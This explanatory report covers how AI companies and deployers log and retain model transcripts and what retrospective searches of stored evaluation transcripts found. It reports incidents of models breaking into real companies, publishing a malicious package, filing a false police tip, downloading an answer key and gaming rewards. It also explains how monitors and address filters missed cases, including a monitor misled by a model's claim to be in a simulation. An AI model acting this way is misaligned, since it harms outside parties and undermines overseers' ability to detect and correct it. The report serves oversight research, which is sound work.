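# Keeping AI Interaction Transcripts as Evidence for Alignment Research

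## What is an interaction transcript, and who can keep one?

An interaction transcript is the record of one exchange with an AI model. With a chatbot, the exchange may be a single question and its answer. With an agent, a model that carries out a task by running commands, editing files or browsing the web, it can go on for hundreds of steps, and the transcript includes each action and its result. A model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change while it works, so the model keeps no record of the session. Anyone who later wants to know what it did, and why, has to start from a transcript that somebody kept.

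The AI company and the deployer mostly decide whether a transcript is kept. The AI company develops the model and usually runs it. The deployer is a business or public body that uses the model in its own product or work. The two organisations' record-keeping choices determine which misbehavior anyone can later find and explain.

A full transcript starts with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the AI company or the deployer sets before the user types anything. The user's messages and files follow, then the reasoning trace (text the model writes to itself before it answers or acts, also called chain of thought), the tool calls (actions the model takes through software) with their results, and the final output. A full transcript also includes the model version, the time and the account, though few copies contain every part.

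### One request and its copies

Suppose an employee of an insurance firm asks Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, to fix a broken program. The firm buys access to Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon Bedrock, a service on which Amazon Web Services (AWS) resells models from several developers.

Claude Code saves the first copy on the employee's laptop. According to Anthropic's documentation, it writes whatever passes through a tool to an unencrypted file, including file contents, command output and pasted text. If the agent opens a file of passwords, the passwords go into the transcript too. Claude Code deletes these files after 30 days by default, but the user can change that period or stop it from writing them. The software developer Simon Willison had 379 MB of them in October 2025 and complained about the automatic deletion (Willison, 2025).

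The insurer can also have Claude Code send a running log to a central collector. By default, the log records who made each request, when, and to which model, as well as which tool ran, for how long, whether it succeeded, and how many bytes went in and out. If the agent wiped a database table, the log would show that the command-line tool ran for two seconds and succeeded, but not what the command was. An administrator has to turn on logging for the text of prompts, answers and tool calls, and even the setting that copies whole requests removes the model's earlier thinking. Anthropic gives each request an identifier that lets an investigator match the central log to the laptop's transcript, but warns that the transcript format changes between versions, which can break the match.

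Robinson (2026), who writes for lawyers about electronic evidence, warns that the most complete account of an incident may be in logs that the organisation neither routinely keeps nor monitors.

There are two possible records at the reseller, one for the insurer and one for AWS. If the insurer turns on "invocation logging", AWS saves the time, account, caller, model and complete input and output of each request to the insurer's own storage. The feature is off by default, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, and it covers requests through only one of Bedrock's network endpoints. AWS keeps its own record to detect abuse. For the Claude Fable models, Anthropic's most capable on general release, it retains prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and may have people review them, according to AWS's *Data retention*, though some customers can obtain an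 exemption. For the older Claude Opus 4.8, AWS retains nothing, whatever the customer has chosen.

Transcripts of interactions on Bedrock never reach Anthropic's servers, because AWS does not share prompts or outputs with the model's developer.

If the insurer had bought Claude through Microsoft Foundry, a rival cloud service, its requests would instead go to a service that Anthropic operates. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, that service runs on Microsoft's machines or Anthropic's own, and Anthropic may review content that its safety systems flag. Both companies attach identifiers so that either can trace a request. Microsoft likewise names Anthropic as the data processor. For OpenAI's models on the same cloud, however, Microsoft tells customers that OpenAI cannot see their prompts or outputs. Who holds the transcript therefore depends on the model as well as the cloud.

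Customers cannot keep the reasoning trace in readable form on any of these routes. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, they receive either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, plus an encrypted copy of the full reasoning that the server decrypts on the next turn. OpenAI also withholds the reasoning text and returns opaque or encrypted items. A deployer that logs everything it receives would still lack the part of the transcript that may bear most directly on why a model acted as it did. AWS describes its own 30-day copy as "prompts and completions", which does not specify whether the raw reasoning is included.

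Some developers publish their models' weights for download. Anyone with enough computing power can run such an open-weight model on their own machines, and the developer receives no transcript. In the summer of 2026, the American testing firm Frontier Security evaluated Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a cybersecurity test. The firm found that the model had downloaded the answer key from the code-sharing site GitHub instead of solving the task, as Robinson recounts. The evidence came from the firm. Resellers may also keep less data on open-weight models. AWS exempts OpenAI's open-weight models from the retention it applies to OpenAI's other models, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

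### Logging, retention, access and purpose

Discussions of "keeping data" often conflate four decisions. Logging is the decision to write a record. Retention is how long the record lasts before deletion. Access is who may read it, and purpose is what they may use it for. A promise about one is little evidence about the others. A company that does not train models on a customer's data may still store that data for years. Zero data retention means that the AI company stores no prompts or outputs after processing, but it does not affect the deployer's own logs.

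Bedrock's settings show that retention, human review and customer access can be decided separately. AWS publishes a ready-made policy for organisations that accept retention for abuse detection but will not allow people to read their content. The Claude Fable models do not work under that policy because their developer requires customers to allow human review. On one of Bedrock's interfaces, a customer can also ask the service not to "store" a response. For some models, AWS may still keep a copy for safety review, and the request then only prevents the customer from retrieving the response later.

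Even for the same transcript, the permitted purpose can depend on how the user shares it. If a Claude Code user sends a transcript through the feedback command, Anthropic keeps a copy for five years and may use it to improve its products. If the same user agrees to share the session after a satisfaction survey, Anthropic keeps it for at most six months and may not train models on it. Both rules come from Anthropic's *Data usage*. For alignment research, purpose is the easiest decision to overlook. A company can hold the transcript a researcher needs, and let some of its staff read it, under terms that cover only the detection of abuse.

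### The kinds of transcript

The insurer's request is business traffic, one of several kinds of transcript. These kinds differ in who holds them and whether they contain personal data about outsiders (people who do not work for the AI company).

| Kind | Usual holder | Outsiders' personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chats | AI company | Yes, about users and the people they write about |
| Business traffic through an API (the interface by which software sends requests to a model) | AI company or reseller | Often, about the business's staff and clients |
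| Deployers' own logs | Deployer | Often, for the same reason |
| The AI company's internal agent sessions | AI company | Some, when agents open real websites, mail or documents |
| Evaluation runs, which test a model | AI company or outside tester | Little by design |
| Training runs, in which a model practises tasks | AI company | Little if the tasks are invented, more if they draw on users' chats |

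The privacy case for quick deletion is strongest in the first three rows and much weaker in the others. After incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations in 2026, Anthropic reported that it runs those evaluations on machines with no access to customer data. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how Anthropic then ran automated monitors over transcripts from its recent internal evaluations to look for models that had broken out of their test environments. Such a search raises few questions of consent.

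Transcripts in the lower rows can also contain third-party or personal data. According to Robinson, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment that same summer, entered the systems of the AI hosting company Hugging Face, and took test answers from its production database. A full transcript of that run would contain another company's data. Training runs can take in personal material because Anthropic trains on consumer chats when the account holder allows it, though it does not train on business customers' prompts unless they opt in.

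### Misalignment and misuse

AI companies search transcripts for misuse, in which a person uses a model to do harm, and for misalignment, in which a model acts against what its developers or users intend without any person seeking the harm. Anthropic made a similar distinction when it excluded threats in which deliberate human harm plays a central role from a 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

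One form of misuse is to send a model hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several examples of misalignment. Claude worked around restrictions to reach data behind an access token or a fee, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Some researchers use "misalignment" more narrowly, for a model that pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions. The broader sense also includes a model that oversteps a limit just to finish the job it was given, and the October cases seem closer to this.

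Most retention rules exist because of misuse. In the clearest example, Anthropic stores prompts and outputs from its "covered models", the most capable ones, for 30 days, even for customers who otherwise have zero data retention. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks, such as an extortion campaign or the repeated variations above, become visible only across many requests. Automated systems scan the stored traffic. By default no Anthropic employee can read it, but a small group of approved reviewers can in some cases, such as when the scan flags something, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Traffic that isn't flagged is deleted after 30 days unless the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

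This design seems reasonable for misuse but fits misalignment less well, mainly because the automated systems look for harmful content. When an agent oversteps, the user's request may be innocent and nearly all of the text unremarkable, with the fault in a single tool call at step 140. A classifier built to spot weapons or extortion is unlikely to flag that session, so it will probably be deleted before anyone reads it. AWS keeps even less for most of OpenAI's models, retaining only the traffic that a classifier has flagged.

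The choice of models follows the same logic, since a rule about misuse naturally starts with those that could do the most damage in the wrong hands. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists only versions of Claude Fable and its restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos. Claude Opus 4.7 is not on the list, yet it attacked a real company's website in four separate evaluation runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The model had been told that it was in a simulation.

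A 30-day retention limit may also be too short. The earliest of those evaluation incidents dated from April 2026, and Anthropic began reviewing the transcripts on July 23. The covered-model rule did not apply to them, but a 30-day limit would have deleted the April transcripts before the review began. The classification of an incident can also change when transcripts are studied again. In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents to operational failure rather than an alignment problem. By September, after rerunning one transcript edited to make it clearer that the targets were real, it described Claude's actions as misaligned, though narrow in scope.

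A store designed only for alignment research would have the opposite weakness. Researchers could often work with a random sample without names or account numbers, but a team tracking an extortionist needs the account numbers to link the requests.

### Why rare failures surface in use

Transcripts from after a model's release are useful partly because the tests companies run beforehand can miss rare behavior. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an outside summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that clearly dishonest behavior appeared in fewer than 0.0002% of responses when the company monitored an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. If the true rate were 0.0002%, or two in a million, a test of 100,000 responses would have about an 82% chance of containing no cases, while a service that produces 100 million responses would produce about 200 cases.

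The conditions also differ, because users bring files, software and instructions that no tester thought to set up. Some failures may occur only with a particular combination of these, and a larger test of the same kind would not find them.

Models can also behave worse in evaluations than in ordinary use. Anthropic considers the misaligned behavior in its evaluation incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible, but transcripts of attack exercises cannot confirm it. Checking it would require records of ordinary use, and a small sample could miss the behavior if it is rare.

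## Which transcripts do AI companies and deployers keep today, and for how long?

Every large AI company keeps records of ordinary use, but for how long depends on the product, the user's settings and whether a classifier flagged the record. One company may delete a question typed into its chatbot after three days, while another may keep the same question in a training dataset for five years.

### One conversation under Anthropic's consumer rules

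Anthropic publishes more separate retention periods than its rivals, so its consumer rules make a useful example. They cover the Free, Pro and Max plans, and Claude Code when used through one of those accounts. Suppose a Pro user has a conversation with Claude on 10 January 2027.

If the user does nothing, the conversation stays in the account with no fixed end date. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps personal data for as long as reasonably necessary. If the user deletes the conversation on 10 March, it disappears from the visible history immediately and from Anthropic's back-end systems within 30 days, by 9 April.

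If the user instead lets Anthropic train on their chats, a choice the company introduced in 2025, Anthropic may keep a de-identified copy (one stripped of direct identifiers) in its training pipelines for up to five years, until January 2032. If the user later deletes the chat, Anthropic will leave it out of future training but will not remove it from a training run already in progress or from a finished model. The company does not specify whether it also erases the de-identified copy then.

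If an automated classifier flags the conversation as a violation of Anthropic's usage policy, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years, until January 2029, and the classifier's scores for up to seven, until January 2034. Deleting the chat probably doesn't change this, because Anthropic reserves the right to keep whatever it needs to combat violations. If the user clicks the thumbs-down button, Anthropic keeps the data attached to that feedback for five years.

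Anthropic also allows itself to keep anonymised or de-identified data beyond these periods, with no upper limit, for "research or statistical purposes". This clause may matter more to alignment researchers than any of the others, because it would let the company build a lasting archive of ordinary conversations that no classifier had flagged. Anthropic does not say in its rules how much data, if any, it keeps this way. For business customers, the clause applies only if their contract permits it.

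Retention periods can change, so a researcher planning a multi-year study can't count on today's. *Data input controls and audit* describes an earlier Anthropic policy, under which the company kept feedback for ten years, compared with five today. It kept business prompts that might break the rules for only 90 days, compared with up to two years now.

### A score without its text

In the example, Anthropic keeps the score five years longer than the conversation. It does not say what the score consists of, but such scores are usually a number or category giving a classifier's estimate of how likely a violation is.

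From scores alone, a researcher could count how many conversations the classifier flagged each month and, if the score is stored with the model's version, see whether the number jumped when a new model came out. Suppose the classifier flagged 400 sessions in March and 900 in April, and a new model was released on 1 April. The new model may have been answering requests that the old one refused, more people may have been making such requests, or an engineer may have made the classifier more sensitive. The researcher couldn't rule out any of these explanations with only the scores. If the text still existed, they could run a single classifier over both months and read a few dozen conversations from each.

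The count is also hard to turn into a rate. Anthropic's seven-year period applies to flagged chats, so the researcher would need a separate record of the total number of chats. The earlier rules set a seven-year period for scores on all products and did not mention flagging.

The bigger limitation is that a score covers only the behavior its classifier was built to detect. If somebody discovered in 2031 that a 2027 model used to delete software tests it could not pass, the old scores would not reveal past cases, because deleting tests breaks no usage policy. Finding those cases would take a retrospective search, meaning a scan of stored transcripts for a behavior nobody was looking for at the time, which is impossible if the text was not kept.

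OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for API traffic for up to 30 days by default. These logs can contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs, so a classifier's score normally expires together with the text it scored. OpenAI excludes the content of customers with zero data retention from the logs, but it is unclear from its documentation whether the classifier outputs for that content are also excluded. If they are not, the logs contain scores for text that was never stored.

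### Seven companies compared

Most companies keep an ordinary consumer chat until the user deletes it. OpenAI does this, according to *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. So does xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, whose consumer FAQ says users can keep their data for as long as they wish (xAI, 2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek keeps what people type for as long as they have an account.

Google is the main exception. Its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* sets a default retention period of 18 months, which users can change to three months, 36 months or no limit. Microsoft also uses 18 months for the older version of its Copilot app. For the version released in August 2026, Microsoft says only that it keeps chats so that users can return to them. Meta decides how long to keep data "on a case-by-case basis", according to its privacy policy as quoted in *Information Retention and Extended Preservation*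 by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms.

The table gives the maximum retention periods in force in 2026. Most companies reserve the right to exceed them for legal or security reasons. "No period" means the company's rules for that product don't specify one.

| Company | Ordinary chats | Deleted chats | Temporary or incognito chats | Chats shared for training | Flagged transcripts | Feedback | API traffic |
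|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No fixed period | 30 days | No period | 5 years, de-identified | 2 years; scores 7 years | 5 years | 30 days |
| OpenAI | Until deleted | 30 days | 30 days | No period | No period | No period | 30 days; some features until deleted |
| Google | 18 months by default | No period; 3 years if people reviewed them | 72 hours | No period; 3 years if people reviewed them | No period; 3 years if people reviewed them | 3 years | Outside the consumer notice |
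| Microsoft (new Copilot app) | No period | No period | No period | Not used to train foundation models | No period | No period | Outside the Copilot rules |
| Meta | No fixed period | No period | Not saved | No period | No period | No period | No period |
| xAI | Until deleted | 30 days | 30 days | No period | No period | No period | 30 days |
| DeepSeek | Life of the account | No period | No period | No period | No fixed period | No period | Developers' apps outside the policy |

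The "30 days" in the table start when the user deletes a chat or, for API traffic, when the request arrives. A consumer chat from 2024 that nobody deleted may therefore still exist, while a business request from October 2026 has already been deleted. Researchers who rely on stored transcripts will tend to have much better evidence about chatbots than about the agents that businesses run.

When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI and xAI keep it if they have already de-identified it and separated it from the account. Neither gives an end date for such copies. xAI promised in its May 2025 FAQ to remove deleted chats within 30 days. Its May 2026 privacy policy repeats that promise, with exceptions for legal, compliance and safety needs, according to ConductAtlas' *Deleted conversations removed within 30 days*. At Meta, deleting a chat removes it from the user's view, but Meta does not explain in its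 instructions when, or whether, it also deletes the copy on its servers.

Companies differ most on temporary chats. Google keeps them for 72 hours, partly to recover from system failures. OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Anthropic's consumer rules give no period for incognito chats, but the company deletes those of business customers within 30 days unless a classifier flags them. Meta keeps the least. According to its *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026), Incognito Chat processes messages in a secure environment that the company cannot see into and saves nothing, so if a model misleads a user there, the only evidence is whatever the user copied down.

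Storing transcripts for longer usually reduces users' privacy. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), which examined what chatbot developers do with people's conversations, lists indefinite retention among the risks. But the companies that keep chats longest by default do so for users' convenience, and researchers don't automatically get access to saved chats.

### Which transcripts get a longer life

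When companies keep some transcripts longer than others, they mostly choose the ones that suggest misuse. The clearest case is Anthropic's two-year rule for flagged content, which also applies to business customers, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*. Anthropic keeps an API request for 30 days if it isn't flagged, but can keep a flagged one for up to two years.

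Before May 2026, Meta's API terms allowed it to retain content for legal compliance or to exercise its rights under the agreement. That month, Meta added a provision for retaining data that its systems had flagged for a possible policy violation, as ConductAtlas' *Llama API Terms of Service* (2026) records. DeepSeek may keep a violator's data for as long as it needs to deal with the violation.

AI companies can still keep some content from customers with zero data retention. OpenAI can notify a particular customer that a model no longer qualifies for zero retention, if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep the content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. It also keeps any uploaded image that appears to show child sexual abuse, whatever the customer has arranged. Anthropic's 30-day rule for its covered models applies to all traffic,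 whether or not it is flagged.

After a year or two, the remaining transcripts of business traffic therefore mostly show suspected rule-breaking by users. They are useful for studying extortion or weapons requests, but they are a poor guide to how often a model misbehaves on its own, because most sessions in which an innocent user got a bad result are gone.

Google's collection is less one-sided because its human reviewers look at a subset of chats both to enforce its terms and to judge whether Gemini's answers were low quality, inaccurate or harmful. Google keeps the reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. It also lists "model thinking steps" among the data it collects, but the notice does not specify whether this means the full reasoning trace or a summary. As described, this store comes closest to what a study of misalignment would need. However, Google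 does not publish how it picks the chats, so a researcher could not say what they represent.

User feedback can also preserve a record of a bad experience, even if nobody broke a rule. When a user clicks thumbs-down on a Claude answer, Anthropic keeps the attached data for five years. But users can report only the failures they notice, so if a model fakes a test result without the user noticing, the user will probably give it a thumbs-up.

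### What deployers hold

A deployer can keep its own copy of transcripts for as long as the law allows, but it often has to opt in. On Amazon Bedrock, for example, a business that never changes the default setting has no text to search. A model's developer may also lack transcripts when customers use the model through another company's cloud. Meta receives no prompts or outputs from customers who use its models this way, according to ConductAtlas' *Meta may use Usage Data to improve API*. It may receive the customer's name, usage volumes and billing figures, which would show how much the customer used the model but not what the model did.

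When customers buy directly from the AI company, transcripts can instead be stored by default. OpenAI's Responses API, one of the main ways to call its models, stores each response for at least 30 days unless the customer turns this off. Other features, including stored conversations, uploaded files and OpenAI's service for running agents, keep data until the customer deletes it. They do this so that software can pick up where it left off, but they may also hold some of the longest business transcripts. Some of these features aren't covered by zero data retention, so customers with that arrangement may still leave transcripts on OpenAI's servers when they use them.

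xAI, which now publishes its developer documentation under the name SpaceXSI, keeps API requests and responses for 30 days to investigate abuse. Customers can also have it record the full traffic of a particular API key for their own review, according to SpaceXSI's *Security*. The company advises most customers against zero data retention, partly because nobody can recover the content afterwards. Its general audit log covers events such as the creation of a key. Under zero data retention, that log is all an administrator has left.

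Office chatbots leave a fuller record. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word and other office programs, keeps a history of staff's questions and the model's answers, which the organisation's administrators manage, according to Microsoft's training for them. Administrators of ChatGPT workspaces set how long data is kept, with a minimum of 90 days, according to OpenAI's listing in the app directory of Slack, the workplace messaging service. Anthropic's equivalent products keep chats until someone deletes them.

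Agents leave records in more places. An agent may call a mapping service, a payment company and a client's database in one session, and each keeps what it receives under its own retention rules. OpenAI warns customers that this applies to tools run by outside companies. A deployer might have the command the agent sent but need another company's logs to find out what the command did.

Coding agents also store transcripts on users' own machines. By default, Claude Code deletes these files at about the same time as Anthropic deletes its copies of ordinary API traffic. An engineer who notices in December that an agent broke something in October may find that both copies are gone.

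In July 2026 a security researcher found that Grok Build, xAI's coding agent, was sending customers' entire code repositories to the company's cloud storage. In one test it uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). Elon Musk, the chief executive, promised to delete everything users had uploaded up to then. It was unclear how long the company had stored the data, or how customers could check that it had been deleted. Users can now turn off the retention of code data with a command. Outsiders can rarely see what is on a company's servers, so the retention periods in the table are best read as promises.

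### The companies' own runs

The retention rules above cover user and customer data. None of the seven companies gives a retention period in these rules for its internal agent sessions, evaluation runs or training runs. Anthropic's earlier rules mention "evaluation" products, but these were trial versions offered to customers.

Some evidence about retention comes from incidents. Anthropic's July 2026 review included evaluation transcripts from April, so the company keeps at least some of them for about three months. It may keep them for years, or each team may decide for itself. The rules don't show whether the other six companies keep any evaluation transcripts even that long.

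The lack of a published retention period for training transcripts is odd, since privacy gives companies the least reason to delete them and they may be the most useful for explaining how a model came to misbehave. Publishing the period would also reveal nothing about customers. Without it, an outsider can't tell whether a company that discovers a fault in 2027 could look for it in transcripts from its 2026 training runs.

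### Last week, last year and the version before

Suppose a researcher at an AI company learns today that the company's coding model sometimes rewrites failing tests to make them pass. The researcher wants to know whether the model did this last week or last year, and whether an earlier version did it.

Transcripts from last week are the easiest to obtain. Ordinary API traffic is still within the 30-day retention period at Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and the session files are still on programmers' laptops. AI developers don't have the traffic of customers with zero data retention, or anything sent through a cloud that does not share it with them, though those customers may have their own logs. The main obstacle is getting permission to use the traffic for research.

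Nearly all of last year's default API traffic is gone, and so are the laptop files. Anthropic's best remaining source is probably coding sessions from consumers who allowed training, which can be kept for five years, though those consumers may not use the model as businesses do. Anthropic would also still have flagged transcripts, but a rewritten test is unlikely to have triggered a flag. At OpenAI, the researcher could use stored agent sessions that customers never deleted, if the terms allowed it. A deployer that had turned on full logging and kept the logs might have the best evidence.

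Transcripts from the earlier version are the hardest to find, because their age matters less than when the company withdrew the model. Thirty days after the last request to an old version, the default API logs contain nothing from it. Saved chats and training copies may go back further, but the researcher needs to know which version produced each one, and the companies do not commit to keeping that label in their retention rules. Records of the old version's evaluation and training runs could answer the researcher's question, if the company still has them.

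## What have searches of stored transcripts found, and what did they miss?

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar. Over the next ten weeks, it searched its stored test transcripts several times and found four break-ins, a false tip to the police and a number of lesser cases, some of them months old.

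### The July review

Anthropic started with 141,006 runs of cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude could have reached the internet. In these "capture-the-flag" exercises, the model has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access. In some runs this was false because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the exercises.

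The review was quick. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the first day and had identified three incidents by the end of the second. They involved six runs:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
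- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for the programming language Python. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude then used to get further into its systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

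Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations before publishing its report, and neither had noticed the attack. If Anthropic had deleted the transcripts, the break-ins might never have been discovered.

Anthropic could have found the six runs sooner. It acknowledged in August that, before July, it monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It did not give the size of the sample. If it had sampled one run in ten at random, there would have been a 53% chance of missing all six. Even if the sample had included one of them, the reviewer would still have had to recognise the problem.

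The office of US Representative Casar complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That seems fair for these cases, since Anthropic began its review only after a rival's disclosure. But Anthropic's staff have caught other problems quickly. In February 2026 they noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. They took this as a sign that the model was gaming its rewards, and undid three days of training. That behavior was much easier to spot than six bad runs among 141,006, because it appeared across many tasks in a training run that people were already watching.

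### The incident from January

The July review missed a break-in. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate the incidents, Anthropic staff came across another set of evaluation transcripts in which Claude had internet access. They scanned these and found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, after trying and failing to abort its task.

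Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes the omission to the search method. The company had relied on an "agentic search" because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. In such a search, a model typically chooses its own queries and follows up leads instead of applying the same test to every file, which is fast but can leave whole folders unopened.

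The July review therefore seems to have failed in choosing which transcripts to read. It left out the January transcripts, so more careful reading would not have helped. The break-ins happened because Anthropic and Irregular were wrong about which environments had internet access, and anyone who relied on the same beliefs to choose transcripts would probably repeat the error.

Anthropic had told Casar's office that the earliest incident dated from April, but the new case dates from January. It also shows that Anthropic keeps at least some evaluation transcripts for more than six months, longer than the April incidents alone would suggest. If the company had deleted them after six months, the January transcripts would have been gone by August.

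### The scan of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as in July. The wider search covered all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. It also covered transcripts from reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards, and logs from subagents, helper models that do parts of an agent's work.

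Having a capable model read all the transcripts would have been expensive, so Anthropic worked in two stages. It first scanned for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet). This left 9.2 million transcripts, about 1.9% of the total, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and, according to Anthropic, no others of similar or worse severity.

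The address filter can miss internet use when the transcript contains no address. For example, an agent might install software by name, leaving only the command and the word "success" in the transcript. An address could also be lost if the tool's output was cut short before storage. Anthropic gave addresses only as examples of what it looked for, so it may have covered some of these cases in other ways.

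The filter also limits what kinds of misbehavior the scan could find. A model doesn't need to go online to delete a failing test or report a result it never obtained, so the first stage would have removed most transcripts of such behavior. The scan is therefore evidence about failures that involve going online, and doesn't show that the 481 million transcripts are free of other kinds.

Claude's review could also miss an incident if the model's reasoning is persuasive. When Anthropic tested a new set of monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, it found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted this. The monitors caught the other incidents they were tested on. The wide scan did pick up the Mythos 5 case, but Anthropic already knew about it by then. The scan might have missed an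 unknown case with equally persuasive reasoning.

Anthropic found that staff who checked flagged training environments had sometimes dismissed real faults as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

The scan found all four known incidents, which is reassuring, but four is a small number to test on. A method that caught only half of such cases would still catch all four about one time in 16. The four were also not a random sample, since they were the ones that earlier searches had managed to find.

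The scan did not cover every transcript. Anthropic included "many" of its non-cybersecurity evaluations, but not all, and outside testers have their own records. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic treated that case separately.

Even with these gaps, the result is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's stored test transcripts do not contain dozens more break-ins like the first four. It is much weaker evidence that there were no milder cases, and Anthropic soon found some.

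### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

At about 11:30 p.m. on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. Claude wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, but it had invented the sighting. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude's task was to come up with example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out.

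Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September and shut down the testing process that day. The tip had gone to spam unread, and the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October.

The discovery took so long partly because Anthropic began with cybersecurity tests and left "lower-risk" ones, including this one, until last. That order was sensible because the cybersecurity tests had already produced break-ins, but it meant that the transcripts staff considered least worrying had to be kept the longest.

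The two-stage scan's address filter also seems unlikely to have helped here, because the model was supposed to be on real websites and nearly every transcript from this test would contain web addresses. The problem was in a few polite sentences that Claude typed into a form. Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or "submit anything destructive", and a reviewer who checked the transcript against that list could easily have passed it. Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content. If so, even the reasoning trace might have looked like routine form-filling, though the police received what appeared to be a witness statement.

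The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's October report, all of which the company considers significantly less severe than the break-ins. In another, its agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form. Novaknown, citing other outlets, dates one to May and 19 to August. If that is right, the agents submitted most of them after Anthropic had started reviewing old transcripts, and the review did not stop the test that was still running.

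### The delays, and a 30-day limit

The table compares each case with a hypothetical rule that deletes every transcript after 30 days. Anthropic has not published exact dates for the break-ins, so some of the delays are ranges.

| Case | Happened | Found | Delay | Would the transcript have survived a 30-day limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | 6 to 8 months | No |
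| Earliest of the three incidents found in July | April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 12 to 16 weeks | No |
| Remaining incidents found in July | Between April and July 2026 | 24 July 2026 | At most 16 weeks | Unknown |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 72 days | No |
| Visa applications | May and August 2026 | By 9 October 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |

In every case with a known delay, a 30-day limit would have destroyed the transcript before anyone looked at it.

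However, these were records of the company's own tests, and the 30-day periods apply to customer traffic. Failures in ordinary use might be found sooner, because a customer whose database disappears is likely to complain, or later, because there is far more traffic and the company's staff can read very little of it. The table can't show which is more common.

The delays also depend heavily on when Anthropic decided to look. Once it looked, it found the first three incidents within a day. A company that ran the same search every week could delete its transcripts after 30 days and still catch cases like these. So one could use the table to argue for more frequent searches as easily as for longer retention, and frequent searches would intrude less on users' privacy.

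Frequent searches alone are not enough, though. A weekly search only works for a behavior that somebody has already thought of, and Anthropic does not seem to have checked all its evaluations for unexpected internet access until OpenAI's disclosure gave it a reason to. The January case is an even stronger argument against a short retention limit. By July the searchers knew exactly what they were looking for and still missed that case, and they could search again only because the transcripts had been kept.

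The table also omits cases that nobody has found yet, and the delays in finding them are still growing. It omits at least one case that Anthropic knows about, because the company redacted an entire incident in the Risk Report it published in August.

Stored transcripts also make it possible to test explanations of a model's behavior. Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 had played down evidence that its targets were real, and wanted to know whether training had taught it to. The company examined training data going back to its Claude 4 models and found examples of such reasoning in reinforcement learning transcripts. The reasoning did not become more common as training went on, which counts against the idea that the training tasks directly rewarded it.

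### When nobody recorded the flags

The August Risk Report also describes a failure in logging. Anthropic pays people, mostly through outside vendors, to talk with its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on any of these conversations. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges.

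The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the recording of flags, so no warning reached a reviewer. Anyone who later searched the flagged conversations would have found none from these platforms and might have concluded that nothing had happened there. Anthropic published its February 2026 Risk Report while the gap was still open and had not considered the platforms as a source of risk.

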